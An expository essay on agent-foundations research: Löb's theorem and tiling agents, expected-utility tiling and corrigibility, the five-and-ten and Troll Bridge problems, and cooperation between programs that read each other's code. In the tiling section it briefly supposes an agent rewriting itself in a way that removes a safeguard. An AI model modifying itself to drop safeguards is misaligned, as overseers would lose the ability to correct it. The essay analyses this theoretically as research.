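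This false belief can affect what the agent does. Suppose its goal is that somebody presses a button at some time. Each generation can either press the button or build a successor that will press it unless the successor finds a proof that some other action reaches the goal. The first agent reasons that its successor will either press the button or do something that T₁ proves will reach the goal. Because T₀ trusts T₁, the agent concludes that the goal will be reached either way, and it may leave the button alone. Its successor reasons the same way about the next generation, and nobody ever presses the button. Each step looks valid because T₀ is wrong about what happens "eventually". *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* calls this the *procrastination paradox* and presents it as the opposite danger to the Löbian obstacle. In the model it studies, naive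 agents either put off an important task forever or cannot justify even obviously safe changes to themselves.

The first two desiderata allow false theorems. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had a proof that T₀ was consistent, but consistency guarantees only that a theory has some *model*, a mathematical structure in which all its theorems are true. The *standard model* of arithmetic contains only the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. No ordinary number encodes a contradiction in ZF, so every model of T₀ must contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones, and in the model, one of these encodes a contradiction.

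They turned this complaint into another explicit requirement, that the agent's beliefs have a standard model. They added it only after a construction had met the other requirements but not this one. It is a good requirement because a proof can settle whether a theory meets it, and readers can follow that proof without having a view on how a rational agent should feel about set theory.

The solution fails the other two desiderata in more obvious ways. T₀ trusts T₁ but still doesn't trust itself. It trusts T₁ because of a fact about set-theoretic proofs, which has nothing to do with whether the successor reasons well.

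### An unknown number of steps

Benja Fallenstein's *parametric polymorphism* meets the new demand. It goes back to a single theory and adds a constant κ (kappa), which stands for some ordinary number. The theory, Tκ, has no axiom that gives κ a value. Its axiom of trust is, for every statement φ,

κ > 0 → (if Tκ proves φ, then φ holds with κ − 1 in place of κ).

If the ordinary numbers are a model of T, they are also a model of Tκ for every value of κ, by induction. When κ = 0, the axiom has no content, so it is trivially true. Now suppose all of Tκ is true when κ = 5. Then anything Tκ proves is also true when κ = 5. When κ = 6, the axiom requires only that whatever Tκ proves is true for κ − 1 = 5, which we just showed. So Tκ is also true when κ = 6, and the same step extends this to 7, 8 and every later number.

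The agent's goal must also be stated in terms of κ, as keeping the world safe for κ steps. Suppose κ is 3. The parent checks that its own first step is safe and builds a successor that also uses Tκ and acts only on proofs that the next κ steps are safe. The parent may lower κ by one and conclude that the two steps after its own are safe. With its own step, that makes the three safe steps it had to prove. Parent and successor use the same theory, so the theory doesn't get weaker from one generation to the next. We can see from outside the theory that κ could be any number, so the agents are in fact safe for as many steps as we like.

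Unlike the tower, Tκ proves nothing new about ordinary arithmetic, because κ may be 0, in which case the axiom has no effect. Tκ proves that every hydra dies if κ is positive, but it cannot prove that κ is positive.

Nobody could say what κ meant to the agent, either. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's readers called it "the number of ineffable mystery". A designer can treat κ as a device in a proof, but the agent is supposed to believe Tκ, and it is unclear what evidence could bear on κ's value or why the agent should care about exactly that many steps. The agent cannot prove that its successors will remain sound after step κ, but it approves them anyway because its goal extends no further. Goals with no deadline, such as getting something done eventually, are difficult to express at all.

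### Technical and fundamental solutions

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described both constructions as *technical* solutions. They get around Löb's theorem but don't explain why a rational agent is entitled to trust a reasoner like itself. A *fundamental* solution would provide that explanation, and the agent's axioms would follow from it. The guard in the tower is a hack because it doesn't follow from such an explanation. Any formula that T can prove for each number but not for all of them is a candidate, and the one about contradictions in ZF was chosen for convenience.

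The researchers published the designs anyway because one consistent example, however odd, is enough to show that the obstacle can be avoided. Löb's theorem had made it seem that an agent relying on proofs could never approve an equally powerful successor. The tower showed that such an agent could, and the dispute shifted to which further properties to require. The standard-model requirement came directly from examining the tower's flaws.

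The rejection of the tower has better support than the rejection of parametric polymorphism. The tower proves a false statement and can leave a button unpressed forever, so even someone with no interest in fundamental solutions has a reason to reject it. Parametric polymorphism has a standard model and avoids that failure by restricting the agent's goals, which is a real drawback. But the objection that κ has no clear meaning doesn't show that the agent would take any wrong action, and it rests on the demand for naturalistic trust, which nobody had managed to formalize.

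Work on proof-based agents has continued on a small scale. James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) describes one that trusts a copy of itself to make future decisions. The agent at first cannot prove itself safe under a rule that accepts provably safe successors, but a change to the rule restores its trust.

### From proofs to expected utility

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for reasoning with probabilities, but he did not show that probabilistic agents tile. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport prove tiling theorems for expected utility maximisers. They say that an agent at one moment trusts an agent at another if, given a particular set of possible modifications, the first does not prefer to modify the second. The definition also covers trust between different agents. Demski and colleagues treat corrigibility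 as a case of such trust, because an AI that trusts people in this sense is content to let them change it.

The agents follow *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent judges every action by the beliefs it started with, choosing what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything. Version 1.0 picks the best action for each observation separately, while version 1.1 picks a whole policy at once.

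The two-line theorem for version 1.1 assumes that the world is fair, meaning that an agent's expected utility depends only on its outward behaviour. In a fair world, an agent can be punished for walking east but not for running on the wrong type of processor. For any policy that involves self-modification, some policy without it produces the same behaviour and so has the same expected utility. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it may be indifferent.

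Demski and colleagues call this result "not very satisfying". The agent fixes every action in advance with a single calculation, so it has no later decisions to trust. This violates the Vingean principle, and no real machine could choose its response to every possible situation at once.

Version 1.0 makes separate decisions, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, and before the second press somebody erases its memory of the first and tells it that this is the second. It earns $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the other press is green with probability q, green has an expected value of $10q and red has an expected value of $5(1 − q), so it presses red whenever q is below 1/3. Such an agent would gain by rewriting itself to choose whole policies, so a tiling theorem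 has to assume that this problem doesn't arise.

The first theorem for version 1.0 directly assumes that whenever a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good. Demski and colleagues object that the agent's trust then comes from "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good".

Their third theorem rests on five assumptions. One is a finer version of fairness, and another is that each self-modification changes only one action, in one situation. The agent must also know that it follows UDT 1.0, though not which actions this leads to. Its separate choices must again fit together, in a narrower sense than before. The fifth and most important assumption is *Faith in Joint Argmax*.

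Suppose an agent could force its later self to take a job worth 8. If it examined all the later options, it would find that the best is worth 10. Faith in Joint Argmax requires the agent to value "whatever my later self finds best" at 10 or more before it examines any of them, so leaving its later self free to choose is at least as good as forcing the job. An agent that expected its later self to make mistakes might value that free choice at 7 and force the job instead.

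Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They admit it is "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle". The agent doesn't have to foresee the action, but it has to estimate the action's value as well as if it did. The assumption is unrealistic, and it covers the case people worry about most, an agent whose later reasoning may be unreliable. The proof also assumes a self-referential probability distribution, which the theorem needs.

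The third theorem delivers one item on the 2013 list, tiling trust, for small modifications. It does so in a probabilistic setting, where the problem with false theorems about ZF doesn't arise. The agent reasons about its own decision rule in general terms, which is a form of reflective trust, but much of that trust is assumed in the premises. Naturalistic trust is still missing because the model puts self-modifying actions in a special class whose effects are certain and known. Demski's follow-up, *Communication & Trust*, relaxes this by giving every action some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation, as he explains in *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026). Picking up a soldering iron and walking too close to a magnet then pose the same sort of problem for a robot.

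*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a later manuscript by a different author, relaxes Faith in Joint Argmax. If the agent undervalues its later choice by at most ε, the error doesn't grow through the proof, so the agent prefers a self-modification by at most ε. For example, if the free choice is worth 10 and the agent values it at 9.5, it can expect to gain at most 0.5 by interfering. The manuscript then considers an agent that repeatedly faces the same decisions and learns from the rewards, and proves that this agent's average preference for self-modification shrinks to zero.

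That is a more believable agent, but each modification can still change only one action. The proof also requires either a condition on how the agent's choices in different situations depend on each other, or a commitment to keep trying every combination of actions forever, though ever more rarely. An agent that acts only once can't use that commitment, and the asymptotically optimal agents were dangerous because they never stopped exploring. The guarantee also holds only on average, so it allows occasional rounds in which the agent would rather rewrite itself, and one permanent rewrite may be enough to remove a safeguard.

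Demski has since moved away from perfecting decision theories. According to *Abram Demski*, his mentor page at the research training programme MATS, he now studies *logical inductors*, idealised reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. He models human scientific and philosophical progress as one inductor and AI progress as another, and wants to know when the first should trust the second. In *What comes with cheap math?* he describes working on this with Anson Berns, largely through exchanges with AI models, and asking Claude to verify everything in the proof checker Lean. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but Demski and Berns still have to judge whether they have reintroduced an assumption like Faith in Joint Argmax.

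## Decision procedures that act against their own proofs

The tiling agents used proofs to decide whether to trust a successor. An agent that knows its own source code can also choose between ordinary actions by proving what each one would lead to. This goes wrong even in a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) attribute the difficulty to the agent being *embedded*, meaning that it is part of the world it reasons about. AIXI, by contrast, is outside its environment, like someone playing a video game. It can treat the environment as a function and pick the input with the best output. An embedded agent's own choice is a fact about that world, and the agent may be able to deduce it. The agent only ever takes one of the available actions, so anything it concludes about the others is a *counterfactual*, a statement about what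 would have happened if it had acted differently.

### Five dollars or ten

In the *five-and-ten problem*, an agent that cares only about money must take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It spends a long time searching for proofs, in ordinary arithmetic, of sentences of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

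These sentences use the "if" of formal logic, where "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0".

1. Suppose arithmetic proves P. A long enough search finds the proof, and since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the 5.
2. It then gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It doesn't take the 10, so the second half is true as well, as is every other sentence that begins "if the agent takes the 10".
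4. So if P is provable, P is true. Arithmetic can verify this from the agent's code.
5. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic therefore proves P.

The agent therefore finds the proof and takes the five-dollar bill. Everything it has proved is true, so further checking would not reveal a mistake. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof *spurious*, since the ten-dollar bill looks worthless only because the agent is not going to take it.

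The fault lies in the translation of "If I took the 10, I would get y" into a logical formula. The sentence is supposed to describe how the payoff depends on the choice, but the formula is much weaker, because it holds for every y whenever the agent can prove it won't take the action.

The code above favours the 5 slightly, since a proof can only lead to the 5. An agent that treated both bills alike and looked for short proofs first would take the 10, because it is very easy to prove that taking the 10 pays 10. But this depends on the universe being simple. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), the programmer Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, considered a universe that runs a long and complicated computation before paying out the 10. The proof that taking the 10 pays 10 then has to follow the whole computation, while the spurious proof can ignore it and stays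 about as short as before. An agent that searches for short proofs first can then find the spurious one and take the 5.

His main example is an agent that receives its proofs from a separate module and checks each one before acting. The module searches only for a proof that the 5 is the better choice. It finds one by the same use of Löb's theorem, the proof passes the check, and the agent takes the 5. Vladimir Nesov, who worked on these problems with Slepnev, commented that such a module "can argue you into doing anything at all".

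A person can know that she will take the $10 bill and still choose correctly. Demski and Garrabrant imagine her asking what would happen if she took the $5, and concluding that she would have to be blind. The prediction is absurd but harmless, because she still takes the $10. They study the problem because it shows that nobody can say how a reasoner should work out the consequences of actions it won't take, not because they expect intelligent machines to fail at choosing between two bills.

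### Playing chicken with the universe

Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, had already published a repair, which relies on a rule that Nesov had worked out earlier that year. The agent uses a formal system S, such as ordinary arithmetic, and follows three steps:

1. If S proves that the agent will not take some action, take that action at once.
2. For every action a, find a payoff u such that S proves "if the agent takes a, the payoff is u". If some action has no such proof, give up.
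3. Take the action with the highest payoff found.

The first step is the *chicken rule*. To check whether S proves a given sentence, the agent uses a halting oracle, which determines whether any program ever stops. The designer therefore doesn't have to choose an arbitrary limit on the length of the proof search.

In the five-and-ten problem, S can prove from the universe's code that the agent gets 5 if it takes the 5 and 10 if it takes the 10. Suppose S also proved the spurious sentence "if the agent takes the 10, it gets 0". The agent cannot get both 10 and 0, so S would prove that the agent does not take the 10. The first step would then make the agent take the 10, and S would have proved something false. This cannot happen if S is *sound*, meaning that it proves only true statements. A sound S therefore has no proof of the spurious sentence, and the agent compares 5 with 10 and takes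 the 10.

The same argument applies to any problem in which S proves a payoff for every action. If S proved two different payoffs for the same action, it would again prove that the agent doesn't take that action, so each action has exactly one provable payoff. Therefore, if S proves that some action is the best, the agent takes it, which is Slepnev's optimality result. His agent also does well on Newcomb's problem, in which the payoff depends on an accurate prediction of the agent's choice.

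If S is sound, the rule never fires, but its presence keeps S from proving in advance what the agent will do. The agent can't reach this conclusion itself, because the argument assumes that S is sound, which S cannot prove.

### Why the theorem did not settle the matter

Slepnev remarked that nobody could say exactly what distinguishes a "silly" counterfactual from a "serious" one. The chicken rule does not define the difference either. It is a hack, although one backed by a theorem, because it leaves the mistranslated formula in place and prevents the situation in which the formula is known to fail.

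One reader suggested calling a conditional silly if the shortest way to prove it is to prove that its first half is false, or that its second half is true regardless. Slepnev answered that he could defeat this definition by tweaking the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. Nesov at first thought that the rule solved a long-standing problem, because it gives a consistent theory of the consequences of every action. He then noticed that one could get the same effect by replacing every occurrence of the agent in the world with an equivalent program that S can't analyse. But anyone who can find all those occurrences has already worked out how the world depends on the agent, which is what needed explaining.

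*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen 2014) showed how hard the chicken rule is to avoid. Its agents know in what order they look for proofs. An agent that first tries to prove that the ten-dollar bill pays 0 and the five-dollar bill pays 5 takes the 5. If it first tries to prove that the 10 pays 10, it takes the 10. When the designer doesn't know the payoffs beforehand, the only search order that guarantees the best action starts every search with the highest possible payoff. This is the chicken rule in another form, since an agent that proved it would not take an action would immediately "prove" that the action paid the maximum.

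He still called the rule "not a wholly satisfactory solution". The agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether an agent able to rewrite its code would keep the rule. The rule also does not carry over easily to agents that use probabilities.

An obvious way to avoid these problems is for the agent to ask what would happen if some other program stood in its place, and pick the program that does best. This gives the right answers in these simple universes. Benson-Tilsen set it aside because it requires somebody to have already marked the agent's place, and he wanted to understand agents that can discover copies of themselves in the world by deduction. Demski and Garrabrant similarly argue that the five-and-ten problem looks easy to us because we have already done "most of the work" by dividing the universe into an agent and a remainder with an agent-shaped hole.

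None of these complaints included a case where the rule led to a bad action, so someone who only wanted the ten dollars had no reason to agree with them.

### Exploring at random

An agent that uses probabilities needs the expected payoff given each action. The probability of B given A is P(A and B)/P(A), which is 0/0 if the agent is certain it won't do A. A little uncertainty about its hardware makes the number well defined, but not necessarily sensible. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and many other things would go wrong. It therefore concludes that the right path is terrible, which may be its only reason for going left.

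Experience would correct this belief if the agent ever went right. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant calls the general obstacle "untaken actions are not observable". *Epsilon-exploration* removes it by forcing the agent to take each action with some small probability ε. The agent must be unable to predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing about the others. If the agent meets similar situations often enough, and its hypotheses include one that fits the world, it eventually learns the consequences of its actions.

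A procedure that acts against its own proofs sometimes takes bad actions on purpose. Demski (2021), in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, gives the example of a button that destroys the world. If an agent explores in 1% of rounds by pressing one of ten buttons at random, it has about a 63% chance of pressing the world-destroying button within a thousand rounds. The asymptotically optimal agents were dangerous for the same reason. Demski would prefer an agent that experiments only when it expects the information to outweigh the harm, but such an agent learns reliably only under further conditions, for example if it knows that no action is catastrophic.

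An agent can draw the wrong conclusion even from harmless exploration. Demski and Garrabrant describe an applicant for a job as a security guard whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A single random theft might benefit the applicant, because the interviewer cannot foresee it or may not think a one-off anomaly worth punishing. But the interviewer won't hire an applicant whose policy is to steal. The agent needs to know the result of having that policy, but exploration measures only the result of a random theft.

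Copies cause a similar problem. If two copies of an agent explore independently, each learns what happens when it deviates alone. Their random choices could be linked so that they deviate together, but Slepnev objected that this amounts to telling the agent where its copies are.

### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat supplied the example that critics of the chicken rule had lacked, and Demski retold it as a story in *Troll Bridge* (2019). An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or stay where it is, which is worth 0. A troll under the bridge blows it up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", leaving the agent with −10. In the first version, the troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses and ordinary arithmetic is inconsistent. Mathematicians are confident that arithmetic is consistent, so crossing is safe.

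The agent looks for proofs about each action's utility and takes the action with the highest provable utility. If it finds no useful proof, it doesn't cross. It has no separate chicken rule but behaves as if it had one, because if it proved that it won't cross, it could also prove that crossing yields 10, and it would then cross. Let C be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose that arithmetic proves C and that the agent crosses.
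2. According to its code, the agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing pays 10 or 0.
3. Arithmetic then proves two different payoffs for crossing, and so proves that the agent does not cross.
4. It follows that arithmetic proves every sentence beginning "if the agent crosses", including the one in which crossing pays 10. Arithmetic can verify that an agent with such a proof crosses. So it also proves that the agent does cross, and is inconsistent.
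5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. So if arithmetic proves C, then C is true. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves C.

The agent can also prove that staying put pays 0, so it never crosses.

One reader noticed that Demski had applied Löb's theorem inside a temporary assumption, which is not valid in general. The order given here avoids that problem because step 6 comes after both suppositions have been discharged. A comment on *pitfalls with proofs* (2022), a later retelling, objects that the agent would have to assume its own consistency, which it can't do. That is a fair criticism of the retelling, but the six steps never assume consistency. They derive an inconsistency from the supposition that the agent crosses.

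Demski accepts this agent's decision not to cross, because it acts only on proofs and cannot prove that arithmetic is consistent. He objects that it is certain crossing would cause an explosion, when it should be unsure what would happen. It reasons as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

In the second version, the decision itself is wrong. The agent now uses probabilities and is certain of whatever it can prove. Under the chicken rule, it still crosses if it gives crossing a probability of zero. Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher expected utility. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. An agent that saw a 1% risk of this should value crossing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. But nearly the same proof works here, so the agent becomes certain that crossing would cause an explosion and stays put. It does so even if the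 explosion has a utility of −0.000001, when crossing would be worth the risk unless the chance of an explosion exceeded 99.99999%. Demski and colleagues used probabilities to get past the Löbian obstacle to tiling, but probabilities don't help here.

Exploration does not solve the problem either. Demski regards it as a close relative of the chicken rule, because one can go from "take any action with probability zero" to "take any action with probability below ε", and then to "take each action with probability ε". So the troll for an exploring agent also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses in order to explore. Demski reports, without giving the proof, that an exploring agent built on a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, before it finds the Löbian proof and stops crossing.

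Dropping the chicken rule brings back the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, which are much more common than trolls, but an agent that keeps the rule won't cross the bridge. Demski calls this a "catch-22".

### Requirements on counterfactuals

Eisenstat (2015) identified the fault before the Troll Bridge problem was posed. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent with two actions. The first yields 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and the second always yields 5. The agent takes the first action only if it can prove that doing so yields 10. Arithmetic proves that the first action yields 0, using a step from "the agent took this action" to "its search for a proof must have succeeded". Eisenstat calls this step "causally backwards" because the search causes the action.

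This suggests requiring an agent that asks what would happen if it took an action to reason forward to the action's effects and not back to its causes. Statisticians do this with causal diagrams. To predict what changing a variable would do, they cut the links between the variable and its causes and keep the links to its effects. Eisenstat's requirement rules out step 2 of the Troll Bridge proof and the prediction that one would have to be blind to take the 5. But he had no method for logical facts equivalent to cutting links.

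Demski's 2021 proposal distinguishes what an agent expects on learning that it will cross from what it expects crossing to bring about. The proposal requires these two expectations to agree in the situations the agent actually faces. Otherwise, he argues, somebody could sell the agent a set of bets that each look fair to it but together guarantee a loss. The proposal also requires that the expectations be allowed to differ in a situation the agent only supposes for the sake of argument.

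In the bridge problem, suppose both expectations start at 10. If arithmetic proves C, the first expectation drops to −10, but the second may stay at 10. The agent can then still cross because crossing looks good, which is not a dumb reason, so the troll leaves it alone. A proof of C therefore no longer makes C true, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply and the proof never appears. Both expectations remain at 10, and the agent crosses.

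This shows that an agent can meet both requirements and still cross. It doesn't show how an agent would arrive at the right expectations, since the 10 in the example is assumed. Demski said he had not constructed such a decision theory. He also considered an agent that follows logic less strictly and would not fully believe C even after proving it. This can also block the argument, but he found it unprincipled, because following logic more strictly normally improves an agent, and here it would make the agent's decisions worse.

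### Is staying put a mistake?

Some readers thought the agent was right. One summarized its reasoning this way: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I have proved my own consistency, so I am inconsistent and the bridge blows up. Demski agreed with the summary and granted that the reasoning was not obviously pathological. But he compared the agent to a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves and decides it is a mistake, because only bad players give up their queen and a bad player would bungle the next four moves.

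Under questioning he gave up part of the comparison, conceding that a player who has already made some foolish-looking moves may sensibly expect to make more. He still rejected circular reasoning in which a move looks foolish only because the player expects to play badly after it, and the player expects to play badly only because the move looks foolish. He thought the agent that relies on proofs might escape this charge because it has an independent reason not to cross, which the agent that weighs risks lacks.

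Defenders of proof-based decision theory have also told Demski that the agent can control whether arithmetic is consistent, in which case its reasoning is sound and the troll is unfair. He accepts that the verdict on their theory depends almost entirely on this point. Another reader objected that the defence confuses what an observer should expect with what the agent's action would cause. An observer who knows the code and sees the agent step onto the bridge should expect an explosion. But the agent needs to know what crossing would cause, and crossing does not cause arithmetic to fail.

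The fairness complaint is stronger against the second version, where the troll reacts to the agent's reasons and not just to its behaviour. In the first version, the payoff depends only on whether the agent crosses and on a mathematical fact, so a program that crosses without any reasoning gets 10. The second version can be changed to meet the same condition. If the agent assigns zero probability only to statements that arithmetic refutes, its chicken clause can fire only if arithmetic is inconsistent. The troll can then respond to that inconsistency instead, and the agent still refuses to cross.

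A more practical reply is that the agent should notice where its thoughts are leading and stop before it finds the proof. Demski answered that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, when its other conclusions are still unreliable. He also acknowledged that Troll Bridge may be too hard and we may have to accept agents that fail it.

On the evidence so far, the refusal is defensible for an agent that acts only on proofs, but it is a mistake for an agent that weighs risks, because no estimate of the odds, however favourable, would change its decision. Demski made this his test for a real Troll Bridge in 2021. The problem must keep the agent from crossing regardless of its initial beliefs, while leaving the impression that it could just cross. A reinforcement learner that does no logical reasoning doesn't meet the test. It may never learn to cross if the troll punishes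 its exploration, but it crosses every time if it starts out thinking that crossing is good.

It is unclear how much the Troll Bridge puzzle matters for machines that learn from data. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations, so that what they learn about themselves counts as evidence about the world, including other agents. The original puzzle can be posed for such an agent only if its predictions follow proofs about its own code. Demski thought it plausible that learning systems would cope with the bridge by discarding hypotheses that failed there. They would then cross without explaining the correct reasoning.

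## Cooperation between programs that read each other's code

Löb's theorem makes one agent turn down ten dollars and stops another from crossing a safe bridge. It can also make two programs cooperate in a game where ordinary game theory predicts they won't. Researchers found this use for the theorem while trying to replace an earlier solution that met every stated requirement but seemed fragile to them. They then worked out what they meant by "fragile", and the resulting requirement led to a better solution.

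### A program that cooperates only with its copies

In the one-shot *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. The table shows the payoffs from *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016), with the first player's points listed first.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
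|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First player defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so they end up with 1 point each when they would have had 2 each if both cooperated.

Suppose each player submits a computer program that can read the other program's source code before choosing. In *Program equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither player can gain by submitting a different one. His program for the prisoner's dilemma, now usually called CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), three earlier works, the first from 1984, had described the same program.

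Two CliqueBots cooperate and earn 2 points each. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and earns at most 1, so neither player has a reason to switch. CliqueBot is also *unexploitable*, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects, because it cooperates only with itself.

But if one player adds a comment or an extra space, or renames a variable, the texts no longer match and both programs defect. Two people who write their programs independently will almost never produce the same text, so in practice CliqueBot would nearly always defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A list of approved variants would help only with those that somebody had thought of.

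Being an equilibrium is also a weak criterion. Tennenholtz proved that programs that compare texts can support, as an equilibrium, any achievable payoffs that give each player at least what they could get while being punished, which is 1 point in this game. In the podcast interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), the game theorist Caspar Oesterheld gives the example of one player who always cooperates and another who cooperates 60% of the time. With the payoffs above, they average 1.2 and 2.4 points respectively, and this unequal outcome is also an equilibrium.

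### Behaviour instead of text

Barasz and colleagues turned the complaint about fragility into a definition. Two programs are *behaviourally equivalent* if ordinary arithmetic proves that they make the same choice against every opponent. A program is *behavioural* if it provably treats equivalent opponents alike.

CliqueBot fails this test. We can write a second program, with a different text, that also cooperates only with opponents whose text is exactly CliqueBot's. The two programs make the same choice against every opponent, but CliqueBot cooperates with itself and defects against the second program. CliqueBot meets the other two requirements, since it cooperates with itself and is unexploitable, so this requirement was missing. The new requirement is useful only in combination with those two, because a program that always defects (DefectBot) is behavioural and unexploitable, and one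 that always cooperates (CooperateBot) is behavioural and cooperates with itself.

The definition doesn't quite match the original complaint. As Filan points out in the interview, two CliqueBots that differ in some trivial detail behave differently, since each cooperates only with its own text, so a behavioural program can treat them differently. The definition still rules out CliqueBot because of the twin, but it doesn't limit how a program treats opponents whose behaviour is only similar. Oesterheld says that robustness in this wider sense is still an intuitive notion. It is unclear, for example, how a program should treat an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time.

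### FairBot

FairBot searches for a proof, in ordinary arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if there is one and otherwise defects. If arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot is unexploitable. It is also behavioural, because an opponent's comments and variable names don't affect what arithmetic can prove about its choices.

When FairBot plays against itself, the two copies cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved. One would have expected both searches to fail, because each copy seems to need the other to commit first. Critch reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what happens, and that none got it right at first. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates with the first".

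1. If arithmetic proves A, the second FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so B is true. In the same way, if arithmetic proves B, then A is true.
2. If arithmetic proves "A and B", it proves each of them, so by step 1 both are true.
3. Arithmetic can verify this from the source code. It therefore proves that if "A and B" is provable, then A and B are true.
4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves A and B. Both programs find the proof they need and cooperate.

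The argument works even if the two programs have different source code. They can be written in different languages and even use different axioms, as long as both sets of axioms include enough arithmetic to carry out these steps.

It matters which action the programs try to prove. If a program cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, two copies of it will both defect, even though it looks more generous than FairBot. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in the four steps shows that each copy will prove that the other defects.

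### An opponent that always cooperates

Barasz and colleagues found a fault in FairBot too. Against CooperateBot, it easily proves that its opponent will cooperate, so it cooperates and earns 2 points when it could have had 3. None of the three requirements forbids this. Their next program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if two conditions hold:

- Arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
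- Arithmetic, with an added axiom that arithmetic is consistent, proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it and earns 3. FairBot passes, but only because of the added axiom that arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot will cooperate. If arithmetic were inconsistent, such a proof would exist, so proving that FairBot defects requires the axiom. Once the second condition is met, the argument from Löb's theorem works as before, and PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

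Some check involving a third program is necessary, though the one against DefectBot may look like a hack. Barasz and colleagues study *modal agents*, which base their choices only on what is provable about the opponent's behaviour. They prove that if a modal agent considers only how its opponent treats it, and provably cooperates with FairBot, it must also cooperate with CooperateBot. Both opponents provably cooperate with it, so it cannot distinguish them.

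Not everyone agrees that FairBot's cooperation with CooperateBot is a fault. Barasz and colleagues argue that it is, using the example of a person who has a cold and is deciding whether to go out. The virus almost certainly won't mutate and put her in hospital, though doing so would give it a small chance of causing a bigger outbreak. With suitable payoffs, she is in a prisoner's dilemma with the virus, and the virus is a CooperateBot. Nobody thinks she should cooperate with it by going out and infecting her friends.

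Oesterheld replies that a program written by a clever opponent differs from a virus. Suppose the other player tosses a coin to choose between CooperateBot and a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. If your program defects against both, it averages (3 + 1)/2 = 2 points. If it cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against the other program, it averages (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5. Oesterheld's full version uses a longer chain of programs, each of which checks how your program treats the one before. The objection to FairBot is therefore sound for opponents that nobody designed, but doubtful for opponents whose designer expected to meet programs like PrudentBot.

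### Why there is no agreed best program

No program, including PrudentBot, can do best against every opponent, because for any program there is an opponent that defects against that program and cooperates with all others. Excluding opponents that inspect the program's text doesn't solve the problem. For example, Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, a modal agent that cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot.

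| Opponent | Points for FairBot | Points for PrudentBot | Points for CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| CooperateBot | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| TrollBot | 1 | 1 | 2 |

TrollBot rewards the gullibility that the other programs were built to avoid. More generally, if two modal agents ever behave differently against a modal agent, some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. The environments that made every policy Pareto optimal worked similarly.

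An alternative criterion could require only that no modal agent can exploit the program. JustBot, which cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot, meets this criterion because it behaves like FairBot against modal agents. But an opponent that cooperates only with programs whose source code is identical to FairBot's will always exploit JustBot.

Barasz and colleagues also define a series of FairBots that need stronger and stronger assumptions before they cooperate. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will fail to cooperate with every member beyond a certain point in the series.

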